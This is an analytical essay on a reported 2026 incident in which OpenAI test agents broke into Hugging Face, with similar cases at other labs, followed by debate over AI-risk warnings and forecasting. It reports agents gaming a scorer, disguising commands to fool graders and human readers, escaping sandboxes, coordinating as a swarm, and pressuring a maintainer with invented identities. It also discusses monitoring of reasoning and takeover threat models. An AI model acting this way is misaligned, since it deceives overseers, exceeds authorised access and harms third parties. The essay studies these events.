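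The known harm was small. Hugging Face found that the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but saw no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI later said agents had also copied some private test data into a public dataset and accessed four accounts on other online services. It found no effect on its own customers' data.

In July OpenAI believed the models had attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, then examined the agents' records and found a different main motive, as Greenblatt (2026) summarises in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Within four hours the agents had worked out how to produce the right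 code for any task without solving it. But they had read that the automatic scorer would also check how they got the code, so they spent days trying to fool it. Their most common reason for attacking Hugging Face was to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how they got the code, so they gained nothing from the attack.

### The other break-ins

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests, where it found three cases of its models getting into other organisations' data. The software writer Fowler (2026) reacted in *Fragments* with a "complete lack of surprise". Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case by 9 September. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic still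 judged their behaviour misaligned, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. In August, CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that Meta had confirmed a case too. In September, The Indian Express reported a Google case in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident during tests in which it had deliberately given models internet access and switched off their hacking safeguards. According to MINT Research's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026), the institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real software project and invented identities to pressure the person who maintained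 it. Staff contained the incident within an hour of detecting it on 28 July. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute described replaying the scenario and telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful.

In September, Nolan (2026) revealed in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year and used it as a message board. The article also revealed that OpenAI had kept quiet about the incident for weeks.

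### "Skynet Day"

The Associated Press reported that 22 July had become known as "Skynet Day". *'Skynet Day'* (Kellman and Bahr, 2026) calls the break-in "a told-you-so moment" for researchers who had warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence. The date marks the reaction to the break-in, which OpenAI had disclosed the day before and its agents had carried out eleven days earlier. Kellman and Bahr also cautioned that the Skynet of the films was not at hand. The incident is a poor match for an uprising story, because Skynet fights people to survive, whereas OpenAI's agents were trying to get a better score on a test.

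The Hugging Face incident fits the loss-of-control warnings much better. The blogger Scott Alexander made the best case for this in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*. In the thought experiment about an AI that turns the world into paperclips, the machine, like these agents, does only what somebody told it to do. For about five years critics had dismissed the paperclip story because language models have no goals and merely imitate people. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, argued that this would stop being reassuring once companies trained models to complete long tasks, because rewarding them for success would teach them to pursue it, whether or not their makers liked the means. Agents that hack a company to pass an exam look very much like what the scenario predicted.

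Some people claimed far more. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) claims vindication in its title. In a roundup by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, a commenter advises taking seriously that "the people who predicted all this will continue to be right". But foreseeing a break-in doesn't make someone right about extinction.

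Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research warned his own side against overclaiming in a post reprinted in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*. He suspected that OpenAI had given some of the models no alignment training, in which case the break-in could not show that such training fails. He was guessing, but OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to attack its infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software.

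### Was it just a badly built sandbox?

Many security specialists saw the incident as a failure of OpenAI's engineering. Klonick's *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026) quotes Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits, who called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argued in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practice could have prevented it entirely. She found talk of rogue models convenient for OpenAI because it made the models look powerful and spared the company the blame.

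Much of the evidence for this view came from OpenAI's account in August. Staff had missed signs of trouble for more than a month. The company had a system for monitoring the reasoning its models write down as they work, but had not switched it on for these tests. OpenAI estimates that the version it uses now would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

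Klonick, a law professor, accepts that the safety community "can plausibly claim vindication", but she thinks the story of the too-powerful machine leads lawmakers to the wrong remedies. She would rather have outside audits, mandatory incident reports and liability for harm to third parties than a kill switch. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced that week, partly supports her view. They cited the break-in as an example of the danger, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a news report on the incident, notes that their draft was dated 13 July, before anyone had announced an attack. The bill's incident-reporting requirement also exempts structured testing, which is what OpenAI was doing.

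A weak sandbox explains how the agents got out, but not why they then attacked another company, which most software that escapes its limits doesn't do. Carelessness is consistent with the warnings, because a company cutting corners to beat its competitors is one way people might lose control. The later disclosures also make it harder to treat the problem as unique to OpenAI. FAI's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) uses the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that complex, tightly connected systems will inevitably produce occasionally. If that description is right, better engineering would make such break-ins rarer but wouldn't end them.

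### Were the agents only doing their task?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, said the day after OpenAI's disclosure that the system had pursued its assigned goal in the cleverest way it could find and "didn't deviate from that fundamental goal" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*). He was more afraid of a model that pretends to pursue its assigned goal while pursuing another, and he saw no sign of that here. The distinction is useful because a model with a hidden goal has a reason to continue after its task ends, while one that only cheats at the task may stop.

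The August reports make it harder to maintain that the agents were "only doing their task". The test asked for a solution by the intended method, so the cheating broke the terms of the task. More than 7% of the transcripts the investigators studied contained commands disguised as other commands. The agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, but the disguised commands would also have misled a person reading those transcripts. Some agents deliberately ended their own runs to collect information for the others, which did not help their own results.

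Some of the agents noted the problem in their written reasoning. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky, then added, "Yet goal solution." Another stopped over the same worry until a fellow agent, which had no authority to give permission, posted that it could go ahead. A few refused to take part, and one of them wrote, "Clearly unethical. We won't." It is doubtful how well such notes reflect what goes on inside a model, but they show that something in its input or training marked the attack as off limits.

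The task explains where the behaviour came from. It does not make the behaviour aligned, since nobody at OpenAI intended this.

### Was it a marketing stunt?

In The Guardian's *Be skeptical of OpenAI's rogue hacker agent story* (2026), the researcher John Thickstun describes a pattern in which OpenAI proclaims that its AI is dangerous and investors conclude that it is powerful. In February 2019 OpenAI declared its language model GPT-2 too risky to release, and that July Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company. OpenAI's wording in July 2026 fits the pattern. The company described an "unprecedented cyber incident" with "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", and it enrolled the victim in a programme for using its models in defence. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reports that Timnit Gebru, who directs the Distributed AI Research Institute,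 called the announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing" that also underplayed the seriousness of what had happened.

OpenAI almost certainly did not stage the break-in. Hugging Face had reported it to law enforcement before anyone knew who was behind it. OpenAI paused part of its training afterwards, and its largest planned training run was still on hold at the end of August, which would be too expensive for a publicity stunt. If OpenAI had wanted to publicise its escaped agents, it also probably would not have withheld the story of the German wiki. Casey Newton made a similar case in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, while disclosing that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

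But Klonick's narrower claim, that OpenAI turned a real failure into a product demonstration, holds despite all these objections. Hugging Face had a commercial motive too. It promotes AI models that anyone can download, and its chief executive shared posts praising one such model, from China, for a "heroic stand" against the attack. Alexander points out that the model had only analysed the logs afterwards. Both companies' motives are a good reason to distrust how they described the incident, but they don't affect whether the agents did what the logs record.

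### Which of the four claims did the incidents support?

A catastrophe forecast makes four claims, about ability, misalignment, failed control and great harm. The incidents support the ability claim up to a point. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the systems of two technology companies and combined them into a successful attack. Similar skill used against a hospital or a power grid could hurt people, though killing most of humanity would take far more. The agents' ability was also the least surprising part of the incidents. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argued the next day that earlier tests had shown the best models could carry out such an attack, and treated their choice to do so as a separate matter.

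The evidence is strongest for misalignment, because it appeared in models from several companies and under different conditions. It is still unclear how common it is in models with their normal safeguards, and whether models that cheat for a test score would ever pursue a goal that required taking power from people.

The evidence on control is mixed. Agents at OpenAI were loose for eleven days before the alert of 19 July, and the company learned of its part in the attack only after the victim had gone public. But people did stop them. FAI's *On the Loose* (2026) notes that the agents never copied themselves out of OpenAI's machines, so the company could end the incident by shutting them down. It could not have done so if they had been running on computers that nobody could find.

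Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, thinks that difference may soon disappear. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she writes that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" from the cheating known six months before to an AI takeover. There is no scale for checking that figure, but her reasoning is easier to assess. She fears that agents could set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, draw newer models into it and gradually gain control of the company's work. She expected agents to be capable of the first step within about six months of August 2026, which puts the deadline for this capability forecast around the end of February 2027.

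The incidents did not test the claim about great harm. Some people found the modest damage reassuring, and Alexander took the economist Tyler Cowen to be one of them. Alexander replied that a patient whose first symptom of cancer is a mild cough should not conclude that cancer is mild. He is right that a first case is weak evidence about the worst case, which also means it can't show that the worst case is extinction.

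### How far should the break-in move anyone?

Suppose an observer thinks the warning that people will eventually lose control of AI has a 10% chance of being right. Out of 1,000 imaginary worlds, the warning is right in 100 and wrong in 900. Suppose also that a break-in like the one in July is 90% likely if the warning is right. If the warning is wrong, the break-in is still 60% likely, because companies in a hurry will sooner or later have an accident with a powerful hacking tool.

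The break-in then happens in 90 of the first 100 worlds and 540 of the other 900. Having seen it, the observer knows that our world is one of those 630, and the warning is right in 90 of them, or about 14%. The general rule, known as Bayes' theorem, is

P(W, given E) = P(E, given W) × P(W) ÷ [P(E, given W) × P(W) + P(E, given not W) × P(not W)]

where W means that the warning is right and E is the event.

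A second observer agrees with all of this except the 60%. She thinks such a break-in would have been only 10% likely if the warning were wrong. It then happens in 90 of the 900 worlds where the warning is wrong and in 90 of the 100 where it is right, so her belief in the warning rises from 10% to 50%.

| Chance of the break-in if the warning is wrong | Belief in the warning afterwards |
|---|---|
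| 90% | 10% |
| 60% | 14% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 2% | 83% |

The two observers started with the same belief, read the same reports and agree about what the warning implies. They disagree only about how surprising the break-in would be to someone who rejects the warning.

This explains why the most worried and the most sceptical commentators agreed that nothing surprising had happened. The computer scientist Newport, in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, wrote that "Nothing fundamentally surprising or scary happened". Alexander called the break-in one of the most predictable things in the world and found it hard to imagine the outlook of anyone whose mind it had changed.

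The swarm moved the people who had not expected it. One of them, who works for an AI safety organisation, wrote *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*. The writer had put the chance of doom at 5 to 15% and had scoffed at the idea that an AI would try to escape during a test, calling it "a ridiculous notion". Afterwards the writer considered serious loss of control the default unless society responds. A change of that size is not irrational, because someone who starts at 10% and gave a "ridiculous" event a 2% chance should end up at 83% after it happens. But the 2% may have been a bad estimate. The writer admits to having judged these things largely by feel and to lacking technical understanding.

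Each later break-in should count for less than the first, because they all came from similar models in similar tests with similar safeguards off. Once the first had happened, the others were likely whether or not the warning was right. Three independent incidents, each 90% likely if the warning was right and 60% likely if it was wrong, would raise belief in the warning from 10% to about 27%, so these should raise it by less. The later break-ins are better evidence of how widespread the problem is than of how it will end.

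### What had each side said beforehand?

What people said before an event is a better guide to what they expected than what they say afterwards. Once it has happened, a sceptic can easily decide that it was always 60% likely, and a worried person can easily decide that no sceptic could have expected it.

The worried side had given fairly specific warnings. In May 2026 METR published a report on AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that documented 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. These included sandbox escapes and attempts to cover tracks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Anthropic had disclosed in April that an early Mythos model, instructed to break out of its sandbox, did so and emailed a researcher. In the week of the disclosure, OpenAI published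 a post about other sandbox escapes by the same research model, according to Kahn and Forlini's *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (2026).

Even so, these warnings did not cover everything that happened. Cotra had assumed that a few agents got out separately. She lists five things she was badly wrong about, including the number of agents, their cooperation and their efforts to disguise their records. She studies such risks for a living, so her errors suggest that the swarm was a surprise even if the break-in was not.

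The sceptics had made fewer claims that an event could contradict. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compared AI to electricity and the internet and rejected the picture of it as a separate species or "a highly autonomous, potentially superintelligent entity". Electricity kills people every year, so accidents with AI are consistent with their view. But more than a thousand agents organised themselves for days, which is a lot of autonomy for a normal technology. The event counts more against the critics who had said that language models have no goals, because that claim was easier to contradict.

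Newport justifies his lack of surprise by citing a Financial Times report that OpenAI's staff had heard warnings of a "breakaway hacking incident" and were "unsurprised" when it came. The Guardian quotes the same report at greater length, describing the staff as "unsurprised but completely 'freaked out'". The warnings support Newport's view that outsiders need not be astonished, but they were also small-scale warnings about loss of control, and they came true. The fuller accounts of August did not change his mind. His *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?* called the explanation of the swarms "relatively mundane".

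By early July 2026, anyone who had followed the field had good reason to expect that an AI agent would soon break into somebody's systems, whatever they thought about the distant future. For them, the break-in alone belongs near the 60% row of the table, and the cooperation and disguised records justify going somewhat higher. People who had thought such behaviour impossible needed to change their views more, but they should have made most of that change in May, when METR published its 44 cases.

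## Why did the warnings of September 2026 spread when earlier ones had not?

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old AI researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on the social platform X that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives". The post had more than 100 million views within days. More senior people had given similar warnings since 2023, but none of their posts had drawn nearly as many views. Coxon's argument was mostly old, but the public had changed, and luck probably played a large part too.

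### Eight warnings compared

| Date | Warning | How far it went |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | An open letter from the Future of Life Institute asks companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months | No leading company paused |
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of today's AI, leaves Google to speak freely about the danger | News around the world |
| May 2023 | Hundreds of researchers and executives sign a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | 70% of American voters agreed in a July poll |
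| May 2024 | Jan Leike leaves OpenAI, writing that safety has "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million views |
| September 2025 | Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Bestseller |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic, writing that "the world is in peril" | About 1 million views |
| July 2026 | More than 1,100 employees of AI companies ask the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI | A weaker political response than in September |
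| September 2026 | Coxon leaves Anthropic | More than 100 million views |

*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the view counts of the three resignation posts. The counts are a rough guide, because one person can account for several views and Sharma's figure covers only the first 48 hours, but the gap between them is too large for any plausible correction to close.

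The public did not reject the warnings of 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a poll of 1,001 voters in which 70% agreed with the extinction statement. But agreeing with a statement in a survey takes little effort, and most of those people apparently went back to thinking about other things.

Interest did not rise steadily after that either. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many users who had expected a great leap were disappointed. Many commentators concluded that the alarm had been foolish. But a disappointing product was only some evidence that superintelligence was further away than people had feared, and no evidence that anyone could control it once it arrived. Yudkowsky and Soares published their book less than six weeks later. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recall that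 people as different as Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon praised the book, and that a congressman held it up in Congress. Even so, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* concluded in November 2025 that warnings about extinction had not mobilised the public for long.

The mood had changed again by the following April. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that Anthropic was keeping a model from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws, and that the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been attacked twice in one week.

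### Coxon's resignation

Coxon had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate against the pressure of competition, though he did not call it fake. He argued that it was inadequate because researchers who see the danger keep working, believing a rival would move faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not make this decision alone.

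Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Two other Anthropic researchers also backed Coxon. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN five days after the resignation that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. The post put the view count at 169 million by then.

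Politicians from both American parties responded within about two days. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, promised a bill to pause AI development. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) notes that the singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously. A friend on the arts desk of a local news outlet also messaged Forlini, who covers AI for Fortune, to ask what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse".

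### What was different in September?

A good explanation for why Coxon's post spread so far should rest on something that was absent, or at least weaker, when Leike and Sharma wrote their earlier posts.

The July break-in at Hugging Face passes this test. *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026) compares the earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, which the break-in and that year's AI breakthroughs in mathematics had since dried out. Forlini likewise thinks the break-in gave people a tangible example of AI going rogue. The July letter complicates this explanation, because more than 1,100 insiders signed it after the break-in and it set off nothing similar. But the letter used the careful language of policy, and OpenAI and the outside investigators did not publish their more disturbing accounts of the agent swarm until 26 August, thirteen days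 before Coxon resigned.

paddo credits Coxon's colleagues. Earlier resignations had met with silence from inside the companies, and this time a serving head of alignment science agreed in public and gave a number. That was unusual, but insiders had endorsed such warnings before. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the extinction statement in 2023, and OpenAI's chief scientist signed the July letter. Hubinger's bluntness was newer than his opinion. His reply may also have been partly an effect of the post's success, since people are more likely to comment on something that everyone around them is already discussing.

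Lichtenberg puts more weight on anger about data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. Data centres were not a political issue when Hinton left Google. Three polling organisations found that American opinion turned against them in February and March 2026, and by September at least 71% opposed having one built nearby, more than opposed a nuclear plant. This anger could explain why people were ready to believe the worst of AI companies. It explains less well why they shared a post about extinction that does not mention electricity bills. It also cannot explain why Leike, writing before the backlash, drew six times as many views as Sharma, who wrote as it began. Leike was better known, and he left OpenAI during a widely reported series of departures.

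Some critics think the attention to Coxon's post was organised. He had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before he posted, and Lambert suspects that he also asked AI safety groups to amplify the post. Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said that a public relations firm booked his interviews, although he had denied working with any third party. But earlier warnings were promoted too, since campaigners organised the extinction statement and publishers promote their books. If publicity could reliably produce 100 million views, an earlier warning would have reached that number. Lambert thinks nobody involved, including Coxon, expected the post to spread as it did.

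### How much was chance?

Small differences in how readily people share a post can produce enormous differences in its reach. Suppose 500,000 people see a post at first, and each round of viewers brings in r times as many new ones. As long as r is below 1, the total is

total views = 500,000 ÷ (1 − r)

If r is 0.5, the post gets 1 million views, about as many as Sharma's. If r is 0.92, it gets 6.25 million, roughly Leike's figure. If r is 0.995, it gets 100 million. These values of r are invented to fit the counts, and real posts do not spread so neatly. But in this calculation, an increase of only about 8% in people's readiness to pass the post on could account for the difference between Leike's audience and Coxon's. Even a hundredfold difference in views could therefore have a much smaller cause, and the hour of posting or the taste of one popular account might be part of it.

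A 2006 experiment supports this. The sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let more than 14,000 people listen to songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. They divided some of the listeners into eight separate groups and showed them how often others in their group had downloaded each song. The same song could be a hit in one group and do poorly in another, although the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

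The July incidents and the resentment of AI companies probably made it likely that some warning would spread widely in the second half of 2026. It looks much more like chance that the warning was Coxon's, though there is no way to test this.

### How an availability cascade works

The newspapers that repeated the tale of Alpha the robot shooting its inventor were an earlier example of an availability cascade. The term comes from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Their 1999 paper, *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, starts from the availability heuristic, a well-known mental shortcut in which people judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. Someone who has just read about a plane crash will tend to overrate the danger of flying.

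A cascade usually begins with a striking event that gives people an example of the danger. Some of them say publicly that the danger is serious. Others, who know little about the subject, take these statements as evidence and come to believe them, which Kuran and Sunstein call an informational cascade. Still others may privately doubt the danger but say the same thing to win approval or avoid criticism, which is a reputational cascade. As both groups add to the talk, the danger comes to mind more easily and so seems more likely to the next person, who joins in. Activists whom Kuran and Sunstein call "availability entrepreneurs" may try to start or speed up the process, for selfish or unselfish reasons.

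September 2026 fits this description fairly well. The break-in had supplied the example. Hardly any of Coxon's readers could assess the risk from superintelligence, so it was reasonable for them to give weight to what Hubinger and two senators seemed to believe. Lambert suspects that some politicians were joining in because the cause had become popular, which would make them part of the reputational side. Before then, concern for reputation may have kept people quiet. Coxon accused executives of expressing fear privately while choosing words for the press that would "sound sensible". If he was right, some of the sudden agreement came from people who had held the belief for years and now found it safe to admit.

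A belief that spreads through a cascade can still be true. Kuran and Sunstein mainly discuss scares they consider exaggerated, such as the one over Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. But their list of cascades also includes the struggle for black civil rights and the fall of communism. They accept that such campaigns can overcome public indifference to a neglected problem, as well as produce mistaken beliefs and wasteful laws.

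A warning's wide reach is evidence that it is true only if true warnings are more likely than false ones to spread widely, and frightening falsehoods spread very well. Sharma's warning and Coxon's were much alike, and the danger did not become a hundred times greater between February and September. The number of people who agree is also a poor guide to whether a warning is true when those people are not independent. A million people who repeat Hubinger's 10% are repeating one man's estimate. Hubinger, Marks, Benton and Coxon provide less evidence than four independent witnesses would, since all of them had worked at the same company and presumably heard the same arguments there.

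The Observation Deck's sceptical *The contagion of fear* (2026) compares the warnings to a cruel prank. As a first-year computer science student, its author went into a crowded computer lab with some friends and announced that a virus was spreading through the machines. Students screamed, pulled out cables and ran from the room, and the pranksters could not stop the panic. The story shows how quickly people act on a warning from someone who seems to know. As an argument about AI, it assumes its conclusion, because the pranksters knew there was no virus, while Hubinger and Coxon appear to believe what they say.

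### Is doom talk marketing?

Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that a company that warns its product could end the human race is also advertising the product's power, and so how much investment it deserves. Sceptics had said the same about OpenAI's disclosure of the break-in.

It is hard to believe that Coxon warned about AI to make money from it. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he left two months before his stock options would have vested, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Coxon also suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI models might be necessary, which someone hoping to sell them would be unlikely to want. Hinton had left Google, and Yudkowsky and Soares work for a non-profit organisation and want governments to forbid that work altogether. Leike's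 case is less clear, because he left OpenAI for its competitor Anthropic.

The objection is stronger against executives who warn and keep building. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon, but paddo points out that under the plan Amodei had published the day before, slowing down "does not mean halting model training". A reader could take that as an advertisement for Anthropic as the responsible company. But if the executives' warnings that month were meant to attract investors, they worked badly at first, since AI stocks fell.

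The entrepreneur Stephen Messer extends the argument to people who have nothing to sell. In *The death of humanity*, Messer (2026) claims that most people who call AI dangerous need it to be dangerous because this makes them important. Coxon has said that he hopes to go on informing the public about AI. But Messer's motives are open to the same suspicion, since he co-founded an AI company and predicts "the most magical age in human history". He is also wrong about how the warnings arose. He says the same people switched from warning about job losses to warning about extinction in late 2023, when the jobs story stopped working. The extinction statement appeared in May of that year, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014, and Norbert Wiener's article in 1960.

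Nobody's motives can show whether the danger is real. A locksmith who warns of burglars has something to sell, but people can check the warning against burglary figures.

### Does it hide present harms?

In June 2023 the editors of Nature asked people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly reply, quotes them as saying that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". In September 2026, *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) called talk of extinction "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with the harm AI already does. Lennard found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing at the time.

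The objection can be tested if it is about what ordinary people worry about, and Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, have done so. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. They registered their hypotheses in advance so that they could not pick whichever result looked best afterwards. They randomly assigned participants to see five news items about existential risks from AI, five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, five about its benefits, or none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines and opening lines in the style of The New York Times, to keep differences in style from affecting the answers. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these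 were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

Reading about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. One of the three experiments gave weak evidence that it did, as participants who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference was not quite statistically significant after correction for the large number of hypotheses, and it did not recur in the next, larger experiment. In the first experiment, reading about extinction also made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harm. Participants thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

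So fear of extinction does not seem to displace people's other fears about AI. But the participants read five short items on one occasion, which is very different from two weeks of heavy news coverage. Even if readers can worry about two things at once, newspapers have limited front-page space and parliaments have limited time for debate. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

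*AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (Bode, 2026) complains that a week or two of coverage hardly mentioned corruption or deregulation, and that objection is still worth taking seriously. But the signatories of the July letter and the opponents of data centres both want companies to build AI more slowly, so alarm about extinction might also help people who care mainly about present harms. Nobody has yet measured whether that help outweighs the loss of coverage.

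### Did the messenger lack standing?

*The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces a reply to Coxon from the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who said he was surprised that anyone could reach such a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job". Bode puts the time on the job at four months and thinks the people giving these warnings lack the experience, wisdom and credentials to do so. Bode also reads Coxon as predicting that software will gain human-level awareness, but the argument Stanciuc describes requires only very capable systems that people cannot control.

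It is unclear how long Coxon spent at Anthropic. One report said he joined in July, which would rule out four months. The dispute matters little, because he had already spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, one of the best-known sceptics about current AI, pointed this out. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) rejects the idea that humanity might be gone by 2030, but he defends Coxon against false claims about his career and observes that Coxon was in a position to speak about some things and not others.

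Coxon's thread claimed that people at the leading companies believe AI could kill everyone, and that they are right to believe it. He was well placed to know what they believe, and Hubinger confirmed it for at least one senior person. But training language models does not give anyone special knowledge of whether humanity will survive them, and Coxon offered little that an outsider could check. Forlini complains that his post contained no documents, no examples of specific wrongdoing and no proposals for the public to act on.

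The AI researcher Ben Goertzel gives a better reason for doubt in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He accepts that Coxon is technically able, but argues that Coxon belonged to effective altruism, a movement in which many people fear AI, before he worked on a large model. If so, Coxon could still be right, but his resignation is weaker evidence about what goes on inside the companies than it would be if he had arrived unworried and changed his mind there.

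In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball objects to the assumption that the people who make a technology must know best where it will lead. That objection also applies to senior people such as Hinton, who has a Nobel prize for his work on AI. On the BBC's Newsnight, Hinton called Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% "not unreasonable". But Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports that he also told CNN that anybody who gives such a probability "is really just making a wild guess".

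## How accurate have the people who warn about AI, and the people who doubt them, been?

In *Yes, you should panic about AI* (2026), the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman claimed that a small group of experts had been making insane-sounding predictions about AI for ten years and had been right again and again, while the sceptics had been wrong about almost everything. Bregman, who used to agree with the sceptics, published the essay in November, two months after Jacob Coxon's resignation.

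Scored records support part of this. Daniel Kokotajlo, Bregman's main example, foresaw much of what AI can now do, and the sceptic Ed Zitron has a terrible record. But people who warn about AI have also predicted events by dates that passed without them, another well-known sceptic has done fairly well, and a large forecasting tournament showed no link between how accurate forecasters were and how much they feared extinction.

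### Kokotajlo's essay of 2021

Kokotajlo was working at a small research nonprofit when he published *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. The essay predicts the development of AI year by year. Collier (2026) interviewed him about it in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Kokotajlo had written down his best guess for the next year, assumed it was correct, and used it to predict the year after.

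*Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like so far* (2025) grades every meaningful prediction its author could find for 2022 to 2024:

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| All three | 19 | 9 | 7 |

More than half the predictions were entirely right, which is remarkable for such a detailed story, though the share fell from 78% in the first year to 44% in the third. (The last two columns of the post's bottom row, 8 and 6, don't match its yearly figures.) The grader spent about an hour on the scores, relied mostly on intuition, and included statements as vague as "The hype is building". The grader also changed several scores after hearing from Eli Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo.

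Kokotajlo did best on the technology. He expected companies to move from text predictors to chatbots, then to models that write notes to themselves before answering, and then to agents. They did so in roughly the years he gave, although he told Collier that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

His predictions about politics and factories were much less accurate. He wrongly expected AI propaganda and censorship to split the internet by 2026, with liberals and conservatives using separate technology, and new chip factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024. The grader also had the impression that the technical predictions were more accurate than those about society.

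Scott Alexander cited the essay as a reason to take Kokotajlo's next project seriously. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says "He got it all right", then immediately adds "Okay, not literally all" and lists exceptions. Readers will probably remember the claim better than the exceptions.

### Is AI 2027 on schedule?

Kokotajlo's next project was *AI 2027*, the scenario from April 2025 that Alexander cited after the Hugging Face break-in. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027, and in 2030 it releases biological weapons that kill most of humanity within hours.

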